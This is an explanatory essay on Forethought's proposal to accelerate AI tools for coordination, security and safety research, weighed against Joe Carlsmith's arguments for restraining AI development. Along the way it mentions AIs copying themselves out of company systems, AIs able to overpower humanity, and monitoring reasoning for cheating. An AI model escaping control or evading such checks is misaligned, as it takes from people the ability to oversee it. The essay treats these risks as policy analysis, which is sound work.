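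The tools for agreement would be used to negotiate, check that countries are keeping a treaty, and watch for weapons building without ordinary surveillance. In a podcast about the paper, Vaintrob describes how automated negotiation might work. Each party has an AI delegate with information about what the party wants and what it is willing to reveal. The delegates test a huge number of proposals with each other, then bring the best one to their humans to accept or reject. Human negotiators usually get through only a few drafts, because each takes so much research and discussion, and they often limit the number of parties for the same reason.

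The remaining tools deal with particular risks. They would automate AI safety research, improve information security, and detect or prevent new pandemic viruses.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest four ways to make such tools arrive sooner:

1. Collect data and write tests. For example, a benchmark that scores the deals a negotiating tool reaches gives developers something to train against.
2. Improve what surrounds an existing model, through extra training or through software that helps it work in steps. Vaintrob recalls an estimate from 2023 that such improvements could be worth 5 to 30 times more compute in the original training.
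3. Persuade company leaders and governments to spend compute on useful applications. This matters more as AIs take over research, because a company can then change its research priorities as quickly as it can reassign its chips.
4. Remove other obstacles, for example by building a better interface, a trusted brand or the privacy protections that some users need.

Anyone can start much of this work without permission. But getting compute means persuading whoever owns it, and Vaintrob says several times in the podcast that she worries about whether people will use the tools. Treaty checking is the extreme case, because one team could build the software, but it would do nothing until two governments that distrust each other agreed to use it.

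### Why they prefer speeding up to slowing down

In their appendices, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue that trying to slow a technology down is inherently somewhat adversarial, because many people want the technology and lose something if it comes late. Hardly anyone objects to a useful tool coming early. They also think speeding a technology up is easier than slowing it down, because progress doesn't require consensus. Only one team has to make a breakthrough, and if one investor backs out of a risky project, another can step in.

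This second argument also implies that a single holdout is dangerous, because if one team is enough to produce a useful tool, one team is also enough to produce an uncontrolled superintelligence. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt don't deny this, and write that slowing down risky AI should be "part of the portfolio", though they consider it less promising and less neglected than speeding up helpful applications.

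Acting without consensus has its own danger, the "unilateralist's curse", which Vaintrob mentions in the podcast. When many groups decide separately whether to build something, the most optimistic group decides for everyone. If twenty groups each have an independent 10% chance of mistaking a harmful tool for a safe one, there is an 88% chance that at least one will build it.

Vaintrob compares the choice to climate policy, where governments can tax pollution or subsidize clean energy. She thinks both have a role but that speeding up clean energy has had a lot of success. The comparison somewhat favors her tools. Solar power reduces pollution because people who buy it need less coal, but a better forecasting tool doesn't make anyone want superintelligence less. A closer match would be a safer type of AI that did most of what a dangerous one could do. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt discuss this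 in an appendix, using the example of AI agents whose workings are relatively easy to inspect. They think it may deserve more attention, but it isn't their main proposal.

### What each tool would do if nobody held back

The table shows what would be left of each tool if nobody stopped anyone from building AI or weapons and no company or country agreed to hold back. The last column is a rough judgment.

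| Tool | What it would still do | What it could no longer do | How much is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease surveillance | Detect outbreaks early | Nothing lost | Nearly all |
| Automated safety research | Make AI safer for every builder who uses the results | Count on extra time to finish | Most |
| Fact-checking | Help people avoid mistakes | Build support for a slowdown | Most |
| Forecasting | Warn people so that they can prepare | Get developers to stop in time | Much |
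| AI for philosophy | Help builders choose better goals for their AI | Get builders to wait for an answer | Some |
| Information security | Protect hospitals and banks, and make it harder for an AI to escape | Keep powerful models away from rivals and criminals | Some |
| Negotiation | Settle other disputes | Find terms for slowing AI down | Some |
| Monitoring for weapons | Show developers how people use their AI | Stop people who are building weapons | Little |
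| Screening of genetic orders | Almost nothing | Keep people from making pandemic viruses | Almost none |
| Treaty verification and enforcement | Almost nothing | Show that others are complying, or make them comply | Almost none |

Some of these restraints apply to people outside AI projects. Screening stops a customer from ordering the ingredients of a virus, and a government can require it by ordinary law without restricting any AI company. Forethought's plan therefore depends less on stopping AI projects than the bottom of the table might suggest.

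Forecasting keeps much of its value even when nobody can be stopped, because people can prepare for many dangers in other ways. If a forecast shows that a new virus is likely, a city can buy masks. A forecast that a company will lose control of a superintelligence next spring is much less useful to people who can't stop the company.

Safety research does most to reduce that danger directly. In the earlier example, ten developers each have a separate 10% risk of losing control of a superintelligence, so there is a 65% chance that at least one does. If automated research produces a method that cuts each developer's risk to 1%, the total falls to about 10% without anyone having to stop. But if one developer ignores the method and is reckless enough to have a 50% risk, the total is 54%, even with the other nine at 1%.

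Research of this kind can also make the danger arrive sooner. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think a negotiating tool would barely affect the overall pace of AI, but they think automating research in one field could help automate it in others. They would weigh any harm from this against the benefit of having the tool sooner.

Information security is harder to classify. Forethought values it partly because it could make an AI less likely to copy itself out of a company's computers, which protects people whatever rivals do. Forethought also values it for limiting the spread of powerful models, which could make it easier for the leading developers to agree not to race. That is a mild form of restraint, since a company that protects its own model doesn't stop anyone else from training one. Better security can also weaken restraint. In a footnote to his essay *AI for AI safety*, the philosopher Joe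 Carlsmith points out that some forms of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the standoff based on threats of sabotage, rely on cyberattacks, which would fail if everyone's computers were secure.

Forethought adds that building tools may be more promising than policy work if AI advances faster than governments can respond. But in that case, tools that help governments negotiate treaties and check compliance would have little time to be useful, and much more would depend on safety research.

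### How far safety work can replace restraint

In *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic but doesn't speak for it, treats restraint as one of three abilities humanity needs. The first is safety progress, the ability to develop more capable AI safely. The second is risk evaluation, the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given step would be. The third is capability restraint, the ability to "steer and restrain AI capability development" whenever safety requires it.

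He compares them to what people need to explore a dark cave, parts of which are covered in a slime that releases poison gas when touched. Safety progress is a heat lamp that melts the slime, risk evaluation is a flashlight, and capability restraint is the ability to wait until the lamp has melted the slime ahead. A stronger lamp shortens the wait, but the explorers can avoid waiting only if the lamp melts slime as fast as they walk. A careful explorer may still die if a careless one goes ahead and touches the slime.

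Capability restraint in Carlsmith's sense is broader than stopping others, since it includes a developer's own caution, voluntary agreements and public attitudes as well as enforcement by governments. A company that is ahead can slow down and use its lead to work on safety, which he calls "burning a lead", or it can drop out of the race. Neither requires anyone else's agreement, but a lead may not last long, and the companies that stay in the race remain dangerous. He therefore thinks restraint by single developers can easily turn out to be inadequate.

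Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* (2025) explains how AI might reduce the need for restraint. AI that helps build better AI creates a feedback loop that could quickly produce systems nobody can control. Safe AI that helps with safety creates another loop, because each improvement in safety lets people safely use more capable AI, which can improve safety further. Humanity stays safe if the safety loop outpaces the first loop or holds it back. In the best case, the safety loop runs so fast that nobody has to wait for it.

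He is optimistic enough about automating alignment research to want a very serious attempt at it, but he writes that restraint "remains extremely important even if automated alignment research is viable". If alignment is hard, even AIs doing the research will need as much time as they can get. He would especially like to slow down during what he calls the "sweet spot", when AIs can greatly improve safety but cannot yet overpower humanity. Pausing earlier would leave researchers with weaker AIs to work with, and pausing later would mean relying on AIs that could take over. But this period may not exist, and if it does, developers may rush through it.

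A year later, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Carlsmith wrote that if alignment is hard, he expects humanity to need some restraint to survive. He also roughly calculated when delay is worthwhile. He puts the existential risk from everything except AI at about 0.1% per year. If a safe superintelligence would remove that risk, each year of delay lowers humanity's chance of survival by 0.1 percentage points, and is worthwhile if safety work reduces the risk from AI by more than that. Carlsmith thinks a reduction of that size should be quite easy to achieve each year for several years, though perhaps not for decades. The calculation leaves out the side effects of a real pause, some of which he thinks could be serious.

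So he thinks safety research can reduce the need for restraint, while restraint gives researchers more time. He disagrees with people who would give up technical work and campaign only for a ban, because he thinks technical work could help in many situations, with or without a pause.

AI could also help restrain AI development. Carlsmith suggests using it to negotiate, to monitor chips, and to inspect sites without revealing secrets. He also lists cyberattacks that shut down dangerous projects and, at the extreme, military enforcement, which he calls one of the scariest applications. A pivotal act would use such attacks and enforcement to stop rivals, but Carlsmith prefers many small improvements by many people to a single decisive act. He doubts that AI will help much if the main obstacle is that governments don't want to pause.

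### A state that would gain by cheating

Defenders of coordination tools can reply that helping two countries reach an agreement they both want is very different from stopping either of them. The table of tools lists both as restraint, which may be too harsh. The easiest test of this reply is a country that would gain by breaking the agreement.

Carlsmith argues that many people overestimate how tempting it is to race. He imagines two countries. If yours builds superintelligence and the other doesn't, there is a 50% chance of extinction. If the other country builds it first, the chance is 60%. If neither rushes, it is 10%. To compare these outcomes, suppose a country values a world order that it leads at 1, a shared order at 0.7, an order led by its rival at 0.2 and extinction at 0. If both countries rush, suppose each is equally likely to finish first. The country can then expect:

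| | The other goes slowly | The other rushes |
|---|---|---|
| It goes slowly | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 |
| It rushes | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | average of 0.50 and 0.08 = 0.29 |

This country should go slowly if the other does, since 0.63 is more than 0.50, and rush only if the other rushes. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. Nobody has to force such a country to keep its word. It mainly needs to know that the other side is keeping its own, which a verification tool could show.

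Suppose instead that the country is more confident and thinks its own project has only a 20% chance of causing extinction. Rushing while the other goes slowly is then worth 0.80, so it would gain by cheating. Forethought's tools could still help. A forecast the country trusted might raise its estimate of the danger, and if the estimate rose above 37%, the country would no longer gain by cheating. A negotiating tool might find a better deal, and if the country valued the shared order at 0.9 instead of 0.7, going slowly would be worth 0.81. Verification could also deter cheating, which would be worth only 0.44 if the other country caught it and started racing again. A chance of just under 50% of getting caught in time would be enough to make complying the better choice.

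None of this requires force, so the reply works for countries that fear either the technology or a race. It doesn't work for a country that expects to win even if everyone else starts racing again, because getting caught would do it very little harm. It also doesn't work for a government that sees no danger and doesn't want to slow down. Carlsmith notes that such a government may not want an agreement at all, and a tool for checking treaties can't constrain a country that never signed one. Others then have to stop that country or accept the risk.

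Threatening to race again is also a poor way to enforce a safety agreement. If the threat fails and both countries rush, Carlsmith's figures imply about a 55% chance of extinction. He thinks the threat of cyber or physical attacks may be needed as a backstop, and suggests countries might even build their approved data centers where they would be easy to attack if the agreement breaks down.

Cheating may also be hard to detect. Data centers are large, but a few researchers can work on better algorithms almost anywhere. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons program for years despite a treaty against such weapons, because the treaty had no effective verification. Carlsmith calculates that if the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, a cheater with a tenth of the leader's compute could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years. He thinks a large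 coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing world-ending AI for at least a few years, but he doubts it could do so for decades.

An agreement that eventually lets AI development continue also needs someone to check whether the next system is safe, which may mean seeing how it works. A national regulator can do this and keep the company's secrets, but an international inspector might pass them to a rival, which could use them in a secret project.

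Vaintrob describes a tool that might help one country prove to another that it isn't using a large stock of chips for something it has promised not to do. The first country gives its records to an AI system that the other country trusts. The system reports only whether the first country is keeping its promise, and that country then confirms that the system has deleted everything else. If this worked, it would remove one of the main reasons for refusing inspections. But both countries would have to trust the same machine, even though each has a strong reason to tamper with it.

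### Coordination tools in the wrong hands

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that some coordination tools could also help "small cliques" gain power and keep it at the expense of the rest of society.

A confidential matching tool could help people organize a coup. Suppose thirty officers would each join, but only if at least twenty others did. None dares to ask the others, because the wrong person might report it. The tool could collect their answers privately and reveal the result only if enough said yes. It could also help thirty engineers refuse to work on a reckless AI project, and Vaintrob hopes that AI might help scientists press their companies to behave ethically. The tool would help both the officers and the engineers unless somebody decided which kinds of agreement to allow.

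Large groups might still gain more than small ones from easier conversation, because they have many more pairs of people who need to trust each other. Five plotters have ten such pairs, while a thousand citizens have nearly half a million. Large groups would lose this advantage if only the wealthy could afford the best tools or if a government kept them for itself.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt worry in particular about tools for making binding commitments. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed Vaintrob for the podcast, imagined a country that connects an AI to the news and programs it to retaliate if a rival does something forbidden. This might make a defensive threat believable, but it would work just as well for extortion. Vaintrob pointed out that somebody could trick the AI with false news. People might also use such tools to commit humanity permanently to a choice it later regrets.

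Carlsmith also worries that, among rival countries, whoever decides which AI projects may continue could end up controlling the most powerful AI as well. Inside one country, an AI regulator could work like an aviation regulator, which can ground an unsafe plane without building planes of its own, but there is no neutral body to do this between rivals. He suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies, requiring them to be open about their work, and setting dates on which their powers expire. These safeguards would also make the regime slower to respond to an emergency and harder to sustain.

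### Which tools people have built

Safety researchers were already using AI for parts of their work in early 2025. Carlsmith mentions AIs that grade other models' answers, check their written reasoning for signs of cheating, and help explain what individual parts of a neural network do. Security tools are also in use. Mozilla, for example, fixed 271 flaws in Firefox with Anthropic's help. Both kinds of tool can do a lot of good without any agreement between rivals.

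Most of the coordination tools were further behind. In February 2026, Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* described 19 possible tools for reasoning and coordination, which it called "just early sketches" meant partly to encourage builders. According to a reply under a Forethought newsletter post, people are continuing several projects from a 2025 fellowship, some with funding from the Future of Life Foundation. This is evidence that people are building tools, but not that the tools are widely used yet.

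Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, also from 2026, covers six of these tools, roughly from most to least achievable with current technology. The first is AI that helps a group find common ground. An experimental version from 2024, the Habermas Machine, had already been useful to the people who tried it, and companies offer similar services. The second is automated negotiation, and one suggested trial is to let AIs negotiate the temperature of an office. Forethought judged that the security needed for high-stakes negotiations did not yet exist, and that nobody had worked out how to make an AI delegate reliably serve its owner's real interests.

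Confidential monitoring, which countries would need to verify an AI treaty, comes last. Forethought suggests starting with easier jobs, such as checking a company's accounts for investors without showing them the details. It also expects diplomats to adopt coordination tools more slowly than businesses. To verify a pause within the next year or two, governments would probably have to rely mainly on human inspectors, satellites and spies.
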